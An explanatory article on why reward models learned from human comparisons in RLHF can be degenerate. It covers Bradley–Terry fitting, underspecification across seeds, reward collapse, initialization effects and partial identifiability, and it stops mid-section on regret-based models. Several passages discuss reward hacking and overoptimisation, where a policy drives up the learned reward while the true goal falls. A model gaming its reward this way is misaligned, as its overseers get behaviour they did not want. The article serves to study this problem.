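# Unsettled causes of degenerate reward functions in reinforcement learning from human feedback

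## What is a degenerate reward function, and how does one arise from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine to pursue a goal that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. People compare pairs of behaviours or answers and mark the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the machine to earn high scores. Early work applied the method to simulated robots and video games. It became famous with ChatGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) now counts it as part of post-training, the methods that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Papers on games and robots often keep the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*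 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces to two independent papers of 2011.

A learned reward function is degenerate when it fits the human comparisons but does not determine the behaviour people wanted. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, linked part of this problem to the reward model's random initial weights. They added that several other sources exist and "may even be unidentified". Any such source must act in one of the training procedure's few parts.

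### The training loop

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent (the robot, or the program playing the game) is in some state, such as the positions of its joints or the picture on the screen, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state and earns a numerical reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, usually with later rewards discounted, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. A designer ordinarily writes the reward function, but RLHF uses a reward model instead.

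*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop that most later work follows. The program records the current policy's behaviour and shows a person pairs of clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long. The person chooses one clip, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. The program stores a choice as a label and a tie as a label split evenly between the two clips, and it discards the incomparable pairs. The reward model then trains on all the labels so far, and the policy trains on the reward model's output. The program draws new pairs from the improved policy's behaviour, and the loop repeats.

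These processes ran at the same time. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, which took between half an hour and five hours in total. The method was meant to save human time, but this meant that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the network extrapolated the reward for the rest.

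### From choices to numbers

A person supplies a choice between two segments, whereas the policy needs a number at every step. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(σ) for the sum of the predicted rewards over a segment σ. The model gives the probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ as

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / [exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)].

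The odds are therefore the exponential of the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

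loss = −[μ ln P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + (1 − μ) ln P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)],

where μ is 1 if the person chose σ₁, 0 if the person chose σ₂ and ½ for a tie. A confident wrong prediction costs a great deal, so Christiano and colleagues softened the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Real people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed rewards, so adding the same amount to every step's reward changes no prediction when the segments have equal length. Because the comparisons could not fix the rewards' overall level, the 2017 system rescaled them to an average of zero. This ambiguity does little harm. A mismatch that Kaufmann and colleagues point out is more troublesome. The reward function is trained to predict comparisons but is used to train a policy. A policy's expected return weights the reward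 of each state and action by how often the policy reaches it, and a newly trained policy may mostly reach states and actions that no comparison covered.

### Prompts and responses

Language models use the same loop with most of the sequence taken out. Lambert gives the correspondence, which in outline is this:

| | Robot or game | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current situation | The prompt |
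| Action | One move | The whole response |
| What follows an action | A new state | Usually nothing; the next prompt comes from a dataset |
| Reward | Often one number per step | One score for the whole response |

Researchers call such a one-step problem a bandit, after the slot machine. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, with the segment's sum replaced by r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x.

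To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and used every pair within a ranking as a comparison (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The reward data covered 33,000 prompts. During policy training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new policy's probabilities depart from those of the starting model. The comparing and training steps can alternate indefinitely, but most of the comparisons were between responses from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

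Researchers have described at least three ways a reward function can be degenerate. These have different remedies, and one is much less of a threat in RLHF than the literature sometimes suggests.

### Does a reward of zero always fit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if all of them have the same expected return. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so gives no basis for choosing between them.

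The worry about zero rewards comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to infer a reward function from watching someone behave well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) uses the word "degeneracy" for the existence of a set of reward functions, usually a large one, that would each make the observed behaviour optimal. The zero reward always belongs to that set, because it makes every policy equally good and therefore optimal. Verma and Kambhampati extend the point to preferences, writing that even with a large amount of feedback the zero reward "will always be a solution".

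A reward function that is zero everywhere is generally not the best fit to human comparisons. It gives both segments in a pair a total reward of zero, so it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. The loss is therefore −ln ½ = ln 2, about 0.693 per comparison, whichever segment the person chose. If people prefer segment A to segment B three times in four, a reward difference of ln 3, about 1.10, gives the matching prediction of 75% and lowers the average loss to 0.562.

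More generally, multiplying any candidate reward by a tiny factor ε gives a reward whose average loss differs from that of a zero reward by approximately −ε times the average of (μ − ½)d, where d is the candidate's sum for σ₁ minus its sum for σ₂. A zero reward can be the best fit only if that average is zero for every reward the network can express, which means that people's choices are unrelated to anything the network can detect. This would happen if the labels were coin flips or if every comparison were a tie. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) leaves uniformly random preferences out of its experiments because they carry no information. Ties were fairly common in the Atari experiments of 2017, where a simulated judge often saw two clips with no points scored in either, but they never made up a large majority.

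The mistake is to overlook that inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF test rewards differently. In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function only has to make the demonstrated policy optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere does that. In RLHF, it has to predict people's choices, so informative choices rule out a reward of zero everywhere. But the reward can still be zero, or any other number, where no comparison was made.

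### Rewards that fit equally well and disagree

Verma and Kambhampati's working definition of degeneracy still holds after the correction. They define it as significantly different reward models explaining the same preferences equally well but yielding very different policies. Three possible behaviours are enough to show how this happens.

Suppose people compare A with B many times and choose A in 73% of cases, but never compare either with C. A reward model that gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0 predicts 73% and fits the comparisons about as well as any model can. It must also give C some reward, because a neural network outputs a number for every input. Whether that reward is −5 or +5, the prediction for A against B is still 73% and the loss is the same. But a policy that maximises the reward picks A if C's reward is −5 and C if it is +5.

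A KL penalty makes the policy's choice less extreme but doesn't remove the conflict. If the policy starts out choosing the three behaviours equally often and the penalty has strength 1, the best policy picks each behaviour with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. It picks C about 98% of the time if C's reward is +5, and about once in 550 tries if it is −5.

Further labels on A and B sharpen the estimate of the gap between them and leave C where it was. Held-out accuracy, the share of unused comparisons that the model predicts correctly, is no help either if those comparisons also involve only A and B. Whatever value C receives comes from outside the comparisons: from the starting weights, or from some feature that C happens to share with A or with B. (Comparing C with either of the others would settle this case. Some ambiguities remain even with unlimited comparisons.)

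Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same pattern in language models. They pretrained five copies of a text model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models of the middle size had nearly the same held-out accuracy, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. But when each reward model chose the best of 16 sampled summaries, two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries more than half the time.

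Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since two of the 16 summaries can be almost equally good. Such near-ties less easily explain why reward models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen outputs markedly lower scores than the model that had chosen them did. The reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also became less similar as policy training went on.

Reward models can give the same answer different raw scores without disagreeing about which response is better. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer, about who created Superman, varied widely. The Bradley–Terry loss permits this. Eisenstein and colleagues note that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt leaves every prediction unchanged.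 It also doesn't change which response is best. The spread in one answer's score could therefore come entirely from this constant, and only a change in the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt can alter the policy.

Banerjee and colleagues' simulation of three possible responses bears more directly on the case of A, B and C. Every response in the simulation has an estimated reward, but some estimates are noisier than others, and the response with the lowest ground-truth reward can receive the highest estimate. Over 1,000 random draws, a policy trained on the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that discounted the uncertain estimates. The cause is noise rather than a missing comparison, but in both cases training pushes the policy toward whichever response the reward model overrates.

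### Rewards that settle into one pattern

A reward function can rank every response correctly and still lose information. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, late in training on ranked responses, the rewards end up with the same distribution for every prompt.

The distribution of rewards should depend on the prompt. Short stories written for the same request vary gradually in quality, so their rewards should spread out, while answers to a question with one correct answer should score either high or low, with little in between. But a ranking records only the order of the responses, and the loss contains only differences between their rewards. If the rewards must stay within a fixed range and the network is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately, every ranking of, say, eight responses leads to the same minimisation problem, and so to the same eight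 rewards, for both kinds of prompt.

A degenerate reward function still separates good responses from bad, but the gaps between its rewards don't reflect how much better one response is than another. Under a KL penalty, training balances gains in reward against distance from the starting model, so the policy will move too far for a negligible improvement on one prompt and not far enough for a large one on another. This can happen even when reward models agree, because they could all collapse to the same pattern.

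### Overoptimisation as a consequence

Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during policy training while the ground-truth reward, which the feedback was meant to express, falls. Skalse and colleagues describe the typical curve, in which both rise at first and then the ground truth collapses. Overoptimisation and degeneracy can each occur without the other, though writers sometimes treat them as synonyms. The same curve appears with hand-written reward functions, which involve no comparisons that could leave the reward underdetermined. Nobody can overoptimise a trivial reward, because every policy scores the same on it.

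Still, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that underspecification, where reward models agree on held-out data but diverge elsewhere, results in overoptimisation. They measured this with a different reward model trained on the same data, because the ground truth for human preferences is not available.

In the example of A, B and C, we assume the ground-truth reward is known. Suppose it is −5 for C, but the reward model assigns C +5. Under the penalty described above, training raises the average learned reward from 2.0 to 4.9, while the average ground-truth reward falls from −1.3 to −4.9. If the ground truth for C had been +5, the same reward model, with the same loss on the same comparisons, would have produced an excellent policy.

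## How much of the problem comes from the reward model's starting weights?

A reward model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, start at random values, so the model assigns some reward to every state even before training on any comparisons. Training corrects these initial rewards where people's choices bear on them, but they can remain elsewhere.

A simplified reward model shows why. Suppose the reward of a state is r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a fixed list of numbers describing the state and w is the list of weights. Write Φ(σ) for the sum of φ over a segment. One training step on one comparison changes the weights by

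Δw = η(μ − P)[Φ(σ₁) − Φ(σ₂)],

where η is the step size, μ the label and P the predicted probability that the person prefers σ₁. The weights can move only along differences between segments that people compared. Any part of the starting weights at right angles to all those differences stays where it was, however many labels arrive.

In the example of A, B and C, with a separate weight for each behaviour, C therefore keeps its random starting reward throughout training. If all three start at the same value, training moves A half a point above that value and B half a point below it, leaving C in between. C then gets the same reward in every run, but no data about C supports that reward, and it is wrong if C is disastrous or the best of the three. In deep networks, states share weights, so training on A and B will usually shift C's reward too, by an amount that depends on the starting weights.

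### Two gridworlds

Verma and Kambhampati studied the effect in gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves up, down, left or right between the cells of a square grid. They used 7×7 and 15×15 grids, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The ground-truth reward was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and a program with access to this reward stood in for the human judge. The agent learned with PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm in which the agent explores without any task reward before any comparisons are collected. PEBBLE normally handles continuous actions, such as a robot's joint movements, so they adapted it to the grids' discrete moves by combining it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available move.

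Common initialization schemes, such as Xavier uniform and Kaiming uniform, draw each weight from a uniform distribution whose range depends on the layer's size. This doesn't make the initial rewards uniform. In the grid environments, the untrained rewards peaked at certain cells and declined smoothly around them, and changing the random seed moved the peaks. The agent did much better when the initial rewards happened to increase toward the goal than when they increased in other directions.

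The remedy is to flatten the rewards before asking the first question. The agent explores for 15 episodes, which PEBBLE requires anyway, and the untrained reward model then learns to output one constant, ε, on every state visited. The loss is

L = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖R(sᵢ) − ε‖₂,

where j runs over the explored trajectories and i over the states in each. Verma and Kambhampati set ε to 0.4. They apply this step once, at no cost in human time, and then run PEBBLE as usual. The comparisons can't detect the choice of 0.4, which only shifts the overall level of the rewards.

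On the 7×7 grid, they compared their method with Xavier uniform, orthonormal weights, all zeros and all ones, averaging three runs of each. Their method had the best overall performance and varied less between runs than every alternative except all zeros, which performed poorly. On the 15×15 grid, they compared it only with Kaiming uniform, and it again performed better. Their method's starting rewards on the larger grid weren't perfectly even, because exploration had missed some cells far from the start, but they were more even than Kaiming's.

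All-zero and all-one starting weights are weak baselines, so the informative comparisons are with Xavier, orthonormal and Kaiming initialization. If every weight is zero, the network's inner units give the same output for every state. The two segments' contributions to the last layer's update then cancel, and no signal passes back through the zero weights to the earlier layers, so the network keeps giving every state the same reward throughout training. If every weight is one and the biases are equal, the units in each layer start as copies of one another and receive identical updates, so a wide network is no more capable than a very narrow one.

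Three runs are also very few for a claim about variability. If returns are roughly normally distributed, one method's standard deviation has to be more than four times another's for a one-sided test at the 5% level to detect a difference. Verma and Kambhampati report returns, not how well the final reward models fit the comparisons, so the differences in return may not be signs of degeneracy. A low return might instead come from a reward model that started with poor weights and needed more training.

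It is harder to establish how the starting weights caused harm. Verma and Kambhampati argue that patchy rewards bias the trajectories the agent collects, so in many early questions the judge compares two nearly identical ones. They also state that flat rewards improved exploration and produced more diverse trajectories, but they don't report a measurement of diversity. If they are right, much of the effect comes from the starting rewards changing which trajectories people get to compare. In PEBBLE this effect should begin a little later, because the first pairs come from the exploration phase, when the learned reward isn't yet driving the agent. Only an experiment that trained reward models from several sets of starting weights on the same fixed comparisons would separate this from the direct effect, in which the starting rewards persist.

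Verma and Kambhampati attribute most of the degeneracy to limited feedback rather than initialization. In their discussion, they call for "a more thorough investigation of potential reasons that worsen the issue".

### Warm starts and oversized starts

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, gave the reward model a deliberately uneven start, rather than a random or flat one. They trained it to predict the bonus that the agent earns during PEBBLE's exploration phase for reaching states far from those it has already visited. When the comparisons begin, the reward model therefore gives higher rewards to unfamiliar states.

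One study of how to cope with wrong labels tested the warm start separately from the filter that removes suspicious labels. On a simulated walking robot, the warm start alone raised the average return from 749 to 821 with 10% of labels wrong, and from 431 to 483 with 30% wrong. These gains could be noise, since the standard deviations over five runs ranged from 93 to 157. On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, the success rate changed little, from 93.1% to 92.7% with 10% of labels wrong and from 22.0% to 25.8% with 30% wrong.

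The warm start made a larger difference when combined with the filter, raising the walking robot's scores from 688 to 909 and from 457 to 741. The filter discards labels that disagree strongly with the reward model's predictions, so if the starting model is poor, the filter discards good labels and the model learns from what is left. The benefit was also larger where labels were scarce, since the walking robot had 500 or 1,000 comparisons and the button task had 10,000 or 20,000. However, the warm start included a second change that could account for part of the gain. After exploration, PEBBLE resets the network that estimates returns, while Cheng and colleagues keep it.

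The clearest failure caused by starting weights occurs in a setting with several judges. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a reward function together with a trust value αₖ for each expert k. In the Bradley–Terry formula, they multiply αₖ by d, the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. A negative αₖ reverses the expert's answers, which is useful when that expert consistently prefers the worse behaviour. But reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves each product αₖd unchanged, so the correct reward and its exact opposite fit the comparisons equally well. A policy trained on the opposite reward would learn the worst behaviour.

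To find out which solution training reaches, they generated artificial trajectories and answers, with 200 random seeds per condition and no policy. Four experts each judged 256 pairs, and they counted the reward as correct if its correlation with the ground truth exceeded 0.5. They varied the size of the starting rewards, measured as the typical difference in reward between two compared trajectories before training. The second column below converts that difference into the confidence with which an untrained model would predict a choice if it fully trusted the expert.

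| Typical starting gap | Confidence before training | Correct: 3 reliable experts, 1 random | Correct: 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | Correct: 1 reliable, 3 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100% | 98.5% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 13% | 34.5% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0% | 16% | 81.5% |

When all rewards start at zero, every expert has equal influence on the first update, so the majority decides the sign, whether or not it is right. When the starting rewards are large, the experts who happen to agree with them gain more influence, and the error reinforces itself. Hosseini and colleagues call initialization scale "a first-order failure mode".

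That is fair for their method, but ordinary RLHF has no trust values to flip, so a reversed reward would contradict most of the labels and training would correct it. The table is also fairly reassuring about normal practice. A gap of 0.5 is roughly what a default network produces, and at that scale training found the correct sign at least 92% of the time in every mixture tested that had more reliable than adversarial experts. The experiment does establish that starting weights alone can determine which of two equally well-fitting rewards is learned, and it does so with far more runs than the gridworlds and no policy to alter the comparisons.

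Hosseini and colleagues set only the last layer's weights to zero, which is simpler than fitting a constant and makes the reward zero in every state, including states that exploration never reached. Unlike an all-zero network, this one can learn, because its earlier layers still respond differently to different states. But those layers still start with random weights, which affect how the first updates spread to states nobody has compared. It is unclear how much zeroing the last layer helps a real policy, because in their component tests on a walking robot, they varied the trust calculation but not the starting rewards.

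### When the starting point is a language model

Developers rarely train a reward model for text from scratch. They take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a new layer that outputs a single score. The new layer's weights may start out random, but nearly all the other weights come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The term "initialization" now covers both the new layer's starting weights and the pretrained ones.

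Banerjee and colleagues nearly isolated the new layer. They first trained one reward model, built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, with about 50,000 comparisons available. They then attached nine more scoring layers of 2,048 weights each, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten layers together. The ten layers' scores differed by more than a constant, because the difference between the scores for the accepted and rejected responses also varied substantially from layer to layer.

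They attribute the layers' disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training. But layers trained in the same pass see the same examples in the same order, so, as described, they differed mainly in their starting weights, though the first layer had also trained for longer. The training was probably too short to erase these differences. At their learning rate, each weight could move by roughly 0.01 in total, whereas a common default starts the weights of such a layer between −0.022 and 0.022. With everything else frozen, the loss has no separate minima where layers could get stuck, so longer training should have brought their predictions on the compared responses together. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence about what the comparisons leave undetermined.

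The pretrained weights matter more than the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning reward models from five pretraining runs, five times each. Two middle-sized models that differed only in fine-tuning seed picked the same best summary out of 16 in 65% of cases, compared with 39% when their pretraining runs also differed and 6% for random picks. For the largest models the figures were 57% and 40%, so the fine-tuning seed alone caused a good deal of disagreement. Average scores can hide this kind of variation. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the spread across five seeds was about 0.011 on a whole reward-model benchmark but 0.072 on one part of it.

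A pretraining seed determines the model's initial random weights. It also determines which sample of text the model is trained on, because pretraining ended before the model had gone through the whole collection once. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the initial weights and the text sample.

Averaging several reward models gives some idea of how much this randomness hurts performance. Using the largest models, Eisenstein and colleagues selected the best of 64 summaries, then used a still larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the starting policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with five that had different pretraining seeds. Some errors remained whichever seeds were varied. After policy training on a dialogue task, about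 half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Averaging five pretraining runs didn't prevent this, and starting weights can't explain an error that all the models share.

Another way to look for the influence of the starting weights is to see which answers a finished reward model scores highest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. Two reward models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma put forms of "love" near the top, while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first.

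Across all ten reward models, the choice of base model helped predict which ones ranked tokens alike, but its effect was small once the analysis included their positions on a public leaderboard (a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for the leaderboard). Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues suspect that this bias carried over from the base models, which learned to expect common words during pretraining. That is plausible, but people may also have preferred responses with plainer vocabulary, and comparing ten public models with different training histories can't separate the two explanations.

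In a later controlled experiment, reported in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. They compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama reward model favoured achievement words, while the Gemma one favoured relationship words. The gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then levelled off without closing.

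The difference was already present before any reward training. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the original Llama model gives achievement words a higher probability than Gemma does, and Gemma gives relationship words a higher probability than Llama does. Christian and colleagues also derived the reward that would turn one language model into the other under a KL penalty. Apart from a constant for each prompt, this reward is proportional to the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response. They weighted it by how likely the models were to give each answer, so that tokens neither model would use didn't dominate. For the step from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of the two models.

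The reward models built on Llama and Gemma learned from identical comparisons but ended up rewarding different values, and no policy determined which comparisons they saw. The evidence is limited to one-word answers on a narrow set of values, and Llama and Gemma differ in design and training text as well as in weights. The difference in what the two reward models favored largely faded with about 100,000 comparisons or more, but a reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two public reward models built on Llama and Gemma also differed strikingly after learning from more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to write and may preserve its leanings too.

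## What would remain undetermined with unlimited comparisons?

Two different reward functions can predict the same odds for every comparison, so no number of labels can distinguish them. The reward is then partially identifiable, which means that unlimited data narrow it down to a set of functions but not to a single one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes what these sets contain for several kinds of feedback. It treats a data source as a function f, which maps each reward function to the data it would generate if collection never stopped. Reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same set if f(R₁) = f(R₂), in which case no learning algorithm can tell them apart. Let g map each reward function to whatever people want from it, usually an optimal policy. The ambiguity does no harm if f(R₁)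 = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A reward function therefore doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Whatever its size, a group of reward functions is harmless if they all lead to the same policy and degenerate, in Verma and Kambhampati's sense, if they lead to very different ones.

### Potential shaping

The best-known harmless change to a reward function is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

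R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes each step's reward count for less than the previous step's. States that end the episode must have a potential of zero.

The extra reward works like a deposit. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and pays Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when discounting has shrunk the payment to exactly the amount received. Over n steps everything in between cancels, and the return G becomes

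G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero, and if it ends, Φ(sₙ) is zero by definition. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. A policy doesn't affect its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Eisenstein and colleagues could add a constant to all the scores for one prompt, which is a special case of potential shaping. A response ends the episode, so shaping only subtracts the potential Φ(x) from the score of every response to prompt x.

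### What the comparisons pin down

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, a number that is larger when the judge makes fewer mistakes. The odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ are then exp β[G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)]. If this judge compares every possible pair of fragments, of any length, again and again, Skalse and colleagues prove that the answers fix the reward of every transition the environment can produce. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the judge picks the transition with probability p, then

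R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln[p / (1 − p)].

Other kinds of comparison leave more open:

| Unlimited comparisons | What they fix | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| All possible fragments, with Bradley–Terry noise | R(s, a, s′) for every possible transition | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories from starting states, with Bradley–Terry noise | Differences in return | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; transitions the agent can't reach |
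| All possible fragments, no noise | The order of returns | Scaling R to cR, with c > 0; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
| Full trajectories, no noise | The order of returns | At least the shaping and unreachable transitions above, and scaling |

The first two rows are reassuring because a policy in the same environment never meets an impossible or unreachable transition, and shaping doesn't affect which policy is best. With noiseless comparisons of fragments, however, changes that preserve the order of rewards can change the optimal policy. How much these comparisons leave undetermined depends on coincidences. For example, in one small environment, an action worth 1 + γ ties with taking an action worth 1 twice, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards.

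### Why mistakes carry information

Surprisingly, a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure outcome worth 1 and an even gamble between outcomes worth 0 and x. If x is 1.5, the gamble is worth 0.75 on average, so the sure outcome is better. If x is 3, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the gamble is better. A judge who compares outcomes and never errs ranks them x, 1, 0 in both cases, so the labels are identical even though the best action is different.

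A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 picks x over 1 in 62% of trials if x is 1.5, and in 88% if x is 3. The same judge picks 1 over 0 in 73% of trials. The gamble is worth taking exactly when x beats 1 more often than 1 beats 0, so the judge's error rates show how far apart the outcomes are, which their order alone does not. Asking a perfect judge to compare gambles directly, rather than their outcomes, would also settle whether to take the gamble. Skalse and colleagues show that such answers determine the reward function except for scaling, shaping and the rewards on unreachable transitions.

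A language model that could always give the best-ranked response to each prompt would need only the order of the responses. But a model can't tailor its approach to every prompt separately, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) explain in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. It has to apply one strategy, such as double-checking its work, to many prompts that it can't tell apart. Choosing a strategy is therefore a gamble over prompts, and the order alone isn't enough to identify the best one. They prove that for any pretrained model with m strategies, and any training method that relies on noiseless comparisons, the result is worse than the best achievable for some utilities, by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't show how often real preferences come near it.

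Noise avoids the impossibility result only if its form is known. Zhao and colleagues consider a judge who prefers the first response with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the responses' utilities. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, but without the exponentials. Utilities of 2 and 1 on one prompt give 67%, and so do utilities of 20 and 10 on another, so we could not learn from any number of answers that the second prompt matters ten times as much. The impossibility result applies again, with a factor that grows at least in proportion to m.

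How often people choose the worse response may not show how much the difference matters at all. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected response in both cases, so the formula assigns both corrections about the same value. They also note that preference datasets usually contain only one label for each pair, so nobody observes the frequencies from which the theorem recovers the reward. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but its frequency estimates then depend on which pairs the network treats as similar.

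One alternative is to ask how much a person would pay to replace one response with the other. Five people gave hypothetical amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took only 6–10% longer than ordinary labeling. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen ones with a squared error 56% smaller than a model trained on choices alone. Training on the amounts should give some advantage at predicting them, so the result is better evidence that the amounts contain a consistent signal than that choices contain none.

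### The free constant

The proof that noisy comparisons determine the whole reward function relies on comparisons involving a clip of length zero, which a person can't watch. In practice, the two segments nearly always have the same length. Adding a constant c to every step's reward then raises both sums equally, with or without discounting, so no number of such comparisons can determine c, however noisy the judge is. Skalse and colleagues leave the full effect of restricting segment lengths as an open problem.

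Adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change which policies are optimal if the task never ends or if every episode lasts the same number of steps. In a task that never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, which is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But if an episode can end early, the final state's potential must be zero, so adding a constant is no longer a form of shaping and can change which policies are optimal.

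Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. A three-step route has a return of −3 and a ten-step route has −10, so the shorter route is better. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the returns to +3 and +10, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes this reversal and suggests it may be one reason why experimenters often force all episodes to the same length. Christiano and colleagues rescaled rewards to an average of zero, which sets the constant by convention and is safe only when episode length is fixed. Verma and Kambhampati's uniform initial reward needs the same care, because in a grid where episodes end at the goal, an initial reward of 0.4 everywhere would reward the agent for each step it stayed away.

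Including segments that end early can help determine the constant added to each step's reward. If one three-step clip reaches the goal after two steps and the other doesn't reach it, the constant is added twice to the first sum and three times to the second, so the comparison depends on its value. For language models, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes asking about individual responses as well as comparing them. Its reward model estimates a mean and a spread for each response. Comparisons alone leave both the constant and the scale undetermined, because multiplying all means and spreads by the same factor doesn't change the predicted preferences. Labels that record whether a response meets each of two fixed standards determine both.

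Comparisons of one-step segments also leave the discount factor undetermined. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 five steps later. Waiting is better if γ = 0.9, since the later reward is then worth 1.18, but not if γ = 0.8, which reduces it to 0.66. Someone who judges only single steps gives the same answers in both cases. This doesn't matter for a language model that gives one response and stops, but it would for one trained over a long conversation.

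### What if people don't add up rewards?

All of these results assume that people judge by comparing sums of rewards. If they judge in some other way, a reward model can converge to the wrong function even with perfect coverage and unlimited labels. A wrong assumption about how people judge is therefore a separate possible cause of degeneracy.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people respond to regret, meaning how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available. Write V\*(s) for the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the best expected return after taking action a there. Then

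regret(σ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

and the probability of preferring σ₁ depends on regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) in the same way as it previously depended on the difference in summed rewards.

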